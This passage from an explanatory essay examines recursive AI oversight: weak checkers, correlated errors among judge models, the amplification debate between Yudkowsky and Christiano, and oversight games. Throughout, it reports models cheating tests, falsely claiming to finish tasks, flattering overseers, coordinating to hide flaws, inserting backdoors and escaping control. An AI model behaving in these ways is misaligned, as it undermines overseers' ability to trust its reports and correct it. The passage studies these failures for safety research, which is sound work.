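Measuring results instead of opinions doesn't easily solve this problem. *TastyBench* (2025) ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations and asked models to predict the order. The models did poorly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of quality.

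AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI systems ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The systems' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. A weak overseer could have compared the scores without understanding the methods, though it would still have had to trust that the benchmarks measured the right thing.

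### What a task has to offer

Zhang and colleagues say a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, however the model responds, and the checker can carry it out reliably. Freivalds' check and Lean meet both conditions. In the confirmation bias study, participants could carry out a search but did not know how likely it was to expose a mistake. An expert's full review of a 60-page assessment might be very likely to find the flaw, but a weak checker can't perform it.

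Even a task that meets both conditions may need too many checks. Suppose the conference schedule in the earlier example has 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks a requirement at random and gets 90% of checks right has a 0.9% chance of finding the conflict each time. To limit the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser would need more than 300 passing checks, about three times the number of requirements. A weak checker is much more effective when a single error affects many possible checks, as in a matrix product, or when checking every step takes little effort, as in Lean.

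These conditions protect an overseer from accepting a false claim, even from a dishonest model, but they don't make the model offer a true one. To guarantee that the checker will accept a true claim, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the model usually answers the checker's questions adequately, and they say explicitly that their method doesn't elicit latent knowledge. If a model knows that the diamond is gone and claims that it is still there, a good enough check can reject the claim. But a rejection can also mean that the model's evidence was poor or that the checker ran out of time, so the overseer still wouldn't know what had happened to the diamond.

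## When several weak models judge better than one

An overseer that can't rely on one weak model can ask several and take the majority answer. The third premise of recursive oversight is that combining weak models, by majority vote or a similar method, improves accuracy. Whether it does depends on how accurate each model is and whether the models make mistakes on different questions.

### The jury theorem

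The classic argument for majorities is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and it makes two assumptions:

- Each member has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is above one half.
- Members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about the others.

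The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. For 11 judges, it is the sum of C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ for every k from 6 to 11, where p is the probability that each judge is right and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only 37% of the time, because voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong.

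Now suppose each judge is still right 70% of the time, but all of them give the same verdict on half the questions, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. On those questions, 11 judges are no better than one. Their overall accuracy is halfway between 70% and 92%, or 81%. Adding more judges can push accuracy toward 100% only on the other half, so no panel can exceed 85% overall.

| Judges | One judge | Three judges | 11 judges | Limit |
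|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent | 70% | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| 45% accurate, independent | 45% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| 70% accurate, one shared verdict on half the questions | 70% | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| 70% accurate on four-fifths of questions, 30% on the rest | 62% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

Judging separately doesn't make weak models independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. These common causes make them more likely to be right or wrong on the same questions. Likewise, developers can run each model in a separate session, but the models will have learned from much of the same text.

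The theorem may still apply to one kind of question at a time, because holding the common causes fixed could make the judges' remaining mistakes independent. But the judges then have to be right more than half the time on every kind of question, including those where the evidence misleads everyone. In the last row of the table they aren't, and the panel still improves with size, but only up to 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with more realistic assumptions and a similarly modest conclusion, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

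On the misleading fifth of the questions, a single judge is right 30% of the time and a panel of 11 only 8% of the time. The average hides this, which is a problem for oversight because a strong model that has learned to win approval would target those questions. Voting removes quirks that only one judge has, which brings the training signal R′ closer to R*. But mistakes that most of the panel share survive the vote, and the model can still learn to exploit them.

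### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so researchers measuring shared errors have to separate them from shared correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

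Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since any model might choose a well-written wrong option. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more often. But even after Kim and colleagues accounted for that, more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, called CAPA:

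CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong option another 0.3% of the time. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 87% of questions, their CAPA is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.3. A CAPA of zero means they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives each option, so it doesn't treat a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split as opposite answers.

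Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key could produce a similar pattern, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. But the models were not yet close to perfect scores, so these errors probably explain only a small part of the trend.

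Similarity to the model being graded also biases a judge. When Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, the judges graded more leniently when a model made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, but 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. This is a problem for recursive oversight, where the helpers may well be earlier versions of the model they judge.

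Newer results mostly agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison, across 62 tasks. Most of the other models were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.90. So capable models don't always make similar errors, but it would be risky to rely on Claude and Gemini to make different ones, because in another recent experiment versions of these two had the most similar errors of any pair on a panel of nine.

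### What nine judges are worth

That experiment comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges came from seven model families. In the main test, they judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, it is

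k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
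| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge is a little unfair, because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best. In the first task, the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 percentage points, so such an overseer would still have gained by taking the panel's vote. It's also debatable whether a model that disagrees with most of 100 people about an ambiguous sentence has made an error. But the last task had fixed answers, and the correlation there was slightly higher, at 0.44.

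Unanimity was weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, which would be expected less than once if they were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, and Kohli found that reliable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

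### Choosing the panel

An obvious remedy is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than one would expect. Suppose two models check false claims and wrongly accept them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

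p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two weak models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore help more than a fairly large gain in diversity.

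Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations among 15 open models, averaging one over pairs from the same family and the other over pairs from different families. They used a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families and 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to test particular pairs than to choose by family.

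Testing normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without one. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they look the same as two models that are right, so the check misses consistent misconceptions, the kind of error an overseer would most like to find. On the worst dataset, 37% of what a typical pair's written verdicts jointly accepted was false, and the check could confirm only 11%.

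Testing pairs can also give a misleading picture of a larger panel. In this example, models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong:

| Question | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both panels, every pair shares exactly one mistake, as chance predicts, so all the correlations are zero. Yet the majority is right on three questions in the first panel and only one in the second. For every question, at least one member of the second panel has the right answer, but the others usually outvote it.

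Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured both problems in real models. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the ratio between the two figures is uncertain, but it is plausible that the true share is higher than predicted, since some problems may be too hard for every current model.

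The other problem is knowing which model to trust. On a mixture of easier questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting from the question which model to trust, but the best closed only 9% of the gap between these two figures, which could have been luck. A panel can therefore include a model with the right answer without helping the overseer identify it.

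Careful selection does help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models responded to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much smaller the responses became when compressed together rather than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. This measure of diversity needs no answer key. Models whose responses shared more structure tended to share more wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority verdicts per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other equally capable panels.

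### Combining without a vote

A panel of specialists can divide up the work instead of voting on all of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. For a question with K options, Yin and colleagues assign one specialist to each option, pick a specialist at random, and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. The answer is usually no, which rules out that option.

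This is enough to estimate how accurate a strong model is. A right answer never matches an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out, while a wrong one matches it once in K − 1 times on average. If the model avoids the ruled-out option with frequency q, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each specialist answer carries less information than an ordinary label, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many specialist answers, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

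On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, estimates based on 120 of these labels averaged 59.2%, close to the 59.5% from the full answer key. But single estimates typically varied by about nine points, compared with four for the same number of ordinary labels. No specialist could have graded the model alone, so there was no best single member to compare against. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems it found outperformed several designed by hand.

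The method relies on specialists being right about their own fields, since nobody else checks them. The experiments didn't test whether they are, because the researchers generated the specialists' replies from answer keys. The method doesn't rely on a majority, so the specialists' errors don't have to be independent and cancel out. The estimate describes average accuracy over many questions, and on any one question an overseer may learn only that one option is wrong.

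Another approach combines several weak models into a single source of training labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of the small language model GPT-2 on different random samples of science questions. One copy of the smallest version was right 66.1% of the time, and 17 copies together were right 68.9% of the time. For the next size up, accuracy rose from 69.4% with one copy to 71.4% with seven. They also tried training each new copy to correct its predecessors' mistakes. The best such ensemble reached 69.5%, compared with 69.2% for its first member alone. The accuracy of later members fell steadily, almost to the level of guessing.

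The benefits shrank further when a stronger model learned from these labels. The largest GPT-2 scored 68.2% whether it learned from one of the smallest models or from all 17. Combining the medium-sized teachers raised its score from 73.0% to 73.8%.

Weak models can also draw on a debate between strong ones. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers over three turns. They trained four copies of a model half that size to judge the answers using the debates, then trained the larger model on the average of their judgments. The larger model scored 92.6% on science questions, compared with 91.5% when trained on labels from a single weak model without debates. It gained 0.6 and 0.7 points on two other tasks. The small gain on a fourth, a dataset of human preferences, means little because even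 training on the correct labels gave only 50.8%.

An ensemble of weak models that each read a different debate consistently beat a single weak model, and also beat an ensemble whose members all read the same debate. Varying what the judges see may therefore be a practical way to make their mistakes less alike. But the weak models had learned to judge debates using questions with known answers, and this skill may not carry over to the harder questions an overseer would face.

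Weak judges may also gain more from debate than strong ones do. In another test of their debate training for mathematics problems, Brown-Cohen and Kenton stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism then improved both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy, whereas early experiments with the normal judge had found no benefit from the extra turn.

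### Shared error and coordination

Models can make the same mistake without any contact. They coordinate when each model's verdict depends on its information or predictions about the others. Suppose two models review a program and both approve it despite a security flaw. If neither has learned to recognise the flaw, they share an error, and a model with different training might catch it. If both detect the flaw but don't report it because each predicts that the other won't either, they are coordinating, and a third model that detects the flaw might do the same.

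Benchmarks like those above measure shared error on questions where the models have no obvious reason to coordinate. A panel of 11 models could make perfectly independent errors on 10,000 test questions and still unanimously approve one dangerous plan. Its measured accuracy of 92% would not predict that failure.

Tieman and Markou cite a case in which AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had authorised, and few refused. Preventing the helpers from communicating removes one route to coordination, but copies of one model might still coordinate because each can predict fairly well what the others will do. Debate gives its participants opposing rewards partly to discourage coordination. A panel whose members all earn the same reward for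 approving lacks this protection, so its reliability depends on what the helpers are trying to do as well as on how much they know.

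## Whether trustworthiness carries over from one round to the next

A panel's reliability depends partly on its helpers' goals, and in recursive oversight each round's helpers come from the round before. The fourth premise is that whatever makes each round trustworthy carries over to the next.

Trustworthiness carries over more easily for old tasks than for new ones. As *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out, developers can probably find a process that makes Aₙ₊₁ behave as well as Aₙ on the tasks that Aₙ handled, but people build Aₙ₊₁ to do more. Suppose Aₙ has scheduled a company's meetings for a year without a complaint, and its successor will also manage the company's bank account. A guarantee that the successor will schedule meetings just as well doesn't cover how it will manage the account.

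### Well-meaning parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's amplification scheme, in 2018, was that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A whole can differ from all its parts. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following an enormous set of written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system could understand Chinese although the person doesn't. If a lack of understanding doesn't carry over from the part to the whole, good intentions may not either.
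2. Good intentions only affect what an agent understands. If the system orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside has no way to express their own taste in food.
3. In amplification, nobody has to understand the whole. Christiano had described workers who exist for a single day and pass questions to one another, without any of them seeing the full picture.
4. The system as a whole may therefore come to understand something that no worker does, such as Hessian-free optimisation, and the workers can't tell whether it is using that knowledge well or badly.

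Letting the workers break the rules when something seems wrong wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't know when to do it. Similarly, every clerk in a bank might honestly approve one small transfer without noticing that 500 such transfers launder money. Yudkowsky concluded that "the parts are aligned" is not a sufficient reason to think a system of this kind is safe, and that the scheme needs some narrower assumption that is true. He didn't rule out that such a system could be safe.

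The objection is most serious when helpers see only small, self-contained questions, as they are meant to under decomposition. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of an AI driver taking someone to an important meeting. Whether it may run over a pigeon on the way depends on whether the pigeon is common or the last of its species. The driver needs to know this or have instructions that cover every such case. Giving every helper the full context would solve the problem, but their jobs would no longer be small and separate.

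An investigator could trace a bad outcome back through the tree of questions that led to it, but not if the outcome came from a distilled model, which doesn't produce a tree.

### Adding ability without adding pressure

Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can make a harmful whole, and said his argument had never assumed otherwise. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores well on a measure that differs from what people want. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a process, and repeat.

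Suppose a manager needs a plan for a business trip. Ten assistants could look up trains, hotels and visa rules, and the manager could combine their answers. Alternatively, a program could generate a million itineraries and keep the one the manager rates highest. The program might well find a better trip, but it would also favour itineraries whose descriptions make bad hotels sound good. Nothing about combining the assistants' answers favours misleading descriptions.

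This answers Yudkowsky's original objection, but it leaves open how far anyone can get without the second kind of search, which defenders of amplification want to use in place of flashes of insight. Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than its workers to find ways to manipulate them if it were optimising for their approval. Christiano accepted that this would put the scheme "back to square one".

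Pressure can also arise unintentionally. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* imagines that H, the person in charge, asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to quickly produce plans H likes. Suppose one plan in 100 relies on flattery, and H accepts flattering plans at twice the rate of others. If each round trains only on accepted plans, the odds of flattery double every time, and after seven rounds more than half the plans rely on it. H would have trouble noticing, because H would rely on the same models to detect the problem. Screening the helpers for signs of corruption creates a similar pressure, since a corrupted helper that looks clean will pass.

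The usual reply is that the helpers should be corrigible, meaning they try to be useful to the person in charge and to keep that person in control. A corrigible helper would tell H that a plan relies on flattery. Supporters hope that corrigibility is easier to learn than human values and that getting it slightly wrong does less harm. A model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to resist correction, while a model that is slightly bad at deferring to people might still let them fix it. But one person who explained this hope also warned that it might be an illusion.

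Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He thinks deference is unnatural for a capable mind, and compares it to believing that 51 is prime while reasoning well about everything else. A mind could hold such a belief, but each improvement in its reasoning would make the belief harder to keep. If he is right, corrigibility would become less stable with each round, and the consequences of losing it would become more serious.

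### X and only X

Ordinary training can also add something unwanted, which Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily test and reward some property X, but they want a system optimised for X and nothing else. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run it on thousands of scrambled cubes and count its moves, but if it also makes the computer's memory give off mobile phone signals, it still gets a perfect score. To catch this, somebody would have to think of looking for it, and the list of possible unwanted behaviours is endless.

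In Christiano's slightly different description of the problem, training that optimises a model only for X can produce a model that is itself optimising for Y, and whose actions then serve both X and Y.

In a chain of overseers, a flaw may do no harm in the round where it first appears. For instance, a third-round model might be slightly too lenient towards answers that resemble its own. It could do excellent work on its own tasks and cause trouble only when it helped to judge the fourth model, so testing it on third-round tasks wouldn't reveal the leniency.

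Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If a model copies a trustworthy person perfectly, it has all of that person's properties and no others, so it can't have a hidden Y. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme and continued to encourage the work, though he didn't think it would succeed.

### Nearly exact imitation

Real imitation is never exact, and the two disagreed about how much safety survives the difference. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the kind of inexactness:

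- If the imitation is exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent, it probably won't hide anything in its Rubik's Cube program.
- If its outputs are merely close to the person's by some numerical measure, he expects the protection to disappear quickly, because a clever system can do a lot of harm with small changes.
- If a human judge merely can't tell it from the person, there is no protection at all against any Y that people can't detect.

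Training usually rewards closeness of outputs or the approval of a judge, so it offers no obvious way to ask for the first kind.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating a mind is harder than surpassing it. Beating the old Go master Shuusaku would take less skill than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a system that could imitate people faithfully would already have to be very powerful, and developers would have to trust it before they had any aligned models to help them check it.

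Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make plenty of mistakes and wanted to ensure that being "a lot dumber" wouldn't break their alignment. One early idea was to train perhaps a million varied predictors and consult a real person wherever their predictions disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this would require a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be fatal and that even a tenfold one probably would be. He had already become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons.

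Today's language models don't settle this dispute, because imitation is only the first part of their training. Even if imitation makes a model fairly safe at first, later training on rewards may not keep it that way, as the snapshots of OpenAI's o3 suggest.

### Informed oversight

One of the two parts of Christiano's remedy for X-and-only-X is informed oversight, in which the overseer has access to a model's thinking as well as its answers.

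Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why the overseer needs this. Suppose agent B oversees a weaker agent A. When A takes an action y, it receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's true value U(y). As with R and R*, the reward reliably encourages A to take valuable actions only if A can't predict the errors in B's estimate, and this is difficult to ensure even when B is smarter than A. For example, a student might copy an essay from an obscure book. Even a teacher who knows far more about the subject may have to search a whole library to discover the copying, because only the student knows which book the essay came from.

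In one version of Christiano's idea, developers train a second model to explain the first one's choices. The two share internal parameters so that the explanations can draw on whatever the first model used, which saves the overseer from having to search for that information. The overseer needs to understand only what the first model knows about how good its action is, not the whole computation.

Some readers asked why the overseer can't reject any action it doesn't understand. Doing so could exclude useful actions, because an action can reliably have good results for reasons much harder to discover than the results themselves. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a rule against unexplained treatments would have prevented that. It's also unclear which actions the overseer would have to reject, because every action has some consequences that it foresees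 and others that it doesn't.

Informed oversight is nearly the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge, since the overseer has to find out what the model knows. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the fifth. If an overseer can't learn what the next model knows, it has no good way to check whether the model is hiding a Y.

The second part of the remedy is to make sure that a model never fails disastrously, even in rare situations. Christiano has described three ways to pursue this:

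- In adversarial training, a second model searches for situations in which the first would behave terribly, and developers train on whatever it finds.
- In verification, developers try to prove that no such situation exists.
- With transparency, they look inside the model to see when it would behave differently.

Each method has an obvious weakness. Adversarial training may miss failures that take too long to find. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, but a model in wide use might run into the 30th much sooner. Verification requires a precise definition of terrible behaviour. If developers keep removing the failures they can see inside a model, the remaining ones may be hidden from them.

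Christiano thought these methods were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model, and he hoped amplification would provide such an overseer. He considered both parts of the remedy unsolved, and said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him either was impossible.

### Small steps

In another exchange, Christiano explained why he was optimistic anyway. He wants to keep alignment as an "inductive invariant", a mathematical term for a property that holds at the start and survives every step. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, he argued, people can build one with an IQ of 199. Training makes models more capable gradually, so the gap between the smartest aligned model and the model in training should always be small. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments took too little account of this, though he didn't claim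 it made the problem easy.

An argument by induction needs a property that each round passes on to the next, and good behavior alone isn't enough. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, asked Christiano what he meant by alignment. Christiano confirmed that an aligned model must avoid misaligned actions and also judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, including in how the successor judges the model after it.

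Armstrong accepted that this property would carry over by definition but found it much less intuitive than niceness. He suspected that any candidate would probably fail in one of three ways. It might not carry over, it might carry over but be too narrow to be useful, or it might already contain everything about human values, in which case the induction would add nothing. He considered it less likely that the induction would work but need only one or two rounds.

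Another critic found a gap in the step from one round to the next. The amplified overseer could be good, on average, at finding inputs that make a model behave badly, but still have a blind spot for the one model that matters, its own successor. Christiano replied that the overseer would test that model repeatedly, so an overseer that failed to find its flaws would not be performing well on average. An overseer that misses 10% of the time doesn't produce a model that fails 10% of the time, because another test can catch what the last one missed. If the misses are independent, five tests in a row will all miss a given flaw only once in 100,000 times. If they come from a blind spot, however, repeating the test doesn't help, and training removes the blind spot only if something reveals it.

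The most basic objection is to the first step, aligning the first model. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's reply, said that any learner able to produce an aligned model, even a very dumb one, would have to be powerful enough to develop unwanted goals of its own. Yudkowsky himself has argued something similar. He doubts that a person with an IQ of 100 could build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years, so the first model in the chain would already have to be very smart, and ordinary training would have to align it without help. He also expects training to leave it with odd exceptions to its intended behaviour, like an image classifier's errors on slightly altered images, and it would bring those exceptions to its work as an overseer.

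Christiano answered that developers can keep training on the strange inputs that the system itself produces, and that the model doesn't have to match human judgment exactly, as long as it stays well away from irrecoverable failures. He also said that the first step involves a model less capable than a person, similar to those that already existed, so anyone who thought it impossible should be able to name something those models couldn't do. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would say they couldn't help much with amplification. If so, that prediction looks wrong, since language models now split up problems and criticise one another's work. But a model can help with amplification without being trustworthy enough to start the induction.

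### Errors that nobody intended

Developers now discuss a version of the induction in which AI systems do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. As in Christiano's argument, the hope is that a small gap between successive agents will keep each assessment within the abilities of the agents doing it.

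Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this chain can break even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Some research tasks lack the clear standards of success that proving a theorem has, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. An important example is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one. Agents that learn from human feedback on such tasks will learn to produce research that looks right to people, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

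Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them miss the model, the chance is at least 2%. Copies of one agent are especially likely to make correlated errors, and they can produce far more research than anyone could check for shared assumptions.

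Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers because later work exposes earlier errors. Here, however, the first clear sign of an error might be a misaligned model that developers have already deployed.

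Current models already make less subtle mistakes of this kind. According to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports finishing such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch most of these errors fairly easily, but the same tendencies are more worrying in research that nobody can readily check.

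As in Yudkowsky's argument, every contributor may mean well and the result can still be disastrous. But this argument requires only that errors go unnoticed for a round or two, not that the system be far smarter than its parts, so it is harder to dismiss for the models that developers will build next. Bowkis and colleagues see better oversight as one of two leading remedies, alongside training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. However, they warn that methods like debate and recursive reward modelling may not work here, because these methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

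### How errors add up

If each round has a 95% chance of succeeding when all earlier rounds have succeeded, the chance that ten rounds all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each round would need about a 99.5% chance of succeeding.

Smaller steps don't automatically improve this, because they also mean more rounds. Suppose developers replace the ten rounds with 20 rounds half the size. The result depends on how much safer each round becomes:

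| Failure rate in each of 20 smaller rounds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

Halving the gap doubles the number of rounds, so it helps only if it cuts the failure rate per round by more than half. Christiano's argument from small gaps therefore depends on how quickly oversight becomes more reliable as the gap shrinks.

The multiplication also assumes that a failed round ruins every later round. If developers noticed four out of five failures and repeated those rounds successfully, only 1% of rounds would go uncorrected, and the chance of ten successes would be about 90%. But a corrupted overseer might help conceal the failure, and developers would then have no chance to correct it in later rounds.

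### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to replace invented percentages with measured ones. They note that regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core stay below one in 10,000 per year. For a ten-round chain to fail no more than once in 10,000 times, each round could fail only about once in 100,000.

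They treat each round as a game in which an overseer tries to catch a stronger model that is trying to get past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

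Each model also has a general Elo score, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They expected a model's skill at a given game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some level, the model can't play at all. Above that level, its skill rises roughly in a straight line, until there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. The models wrote programs to play a simple counting game against one another, and all three stages appeared in the results.

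The researchers then had 14 models, from a small Llama model to a version of GPT-4o, play four oversight games in both roles, with one model missing from each of two games. They fitted a line to each role and used the lines to calculate how often a whole chain would succeed if the last model's general score was 400 points above the first overseer's. With a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about nine times out of ten.

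| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one player secretly working against them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model has deliberately put in a program | Overseen model | 10.0% |
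| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random in a single round would be right half the time. The trend in debate is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. But on one of the four sets of questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

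The opposite trend in Backdoor Code is the most worrying, though it partly reflects programming skill. More capable models wrote working flaws more often, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models.

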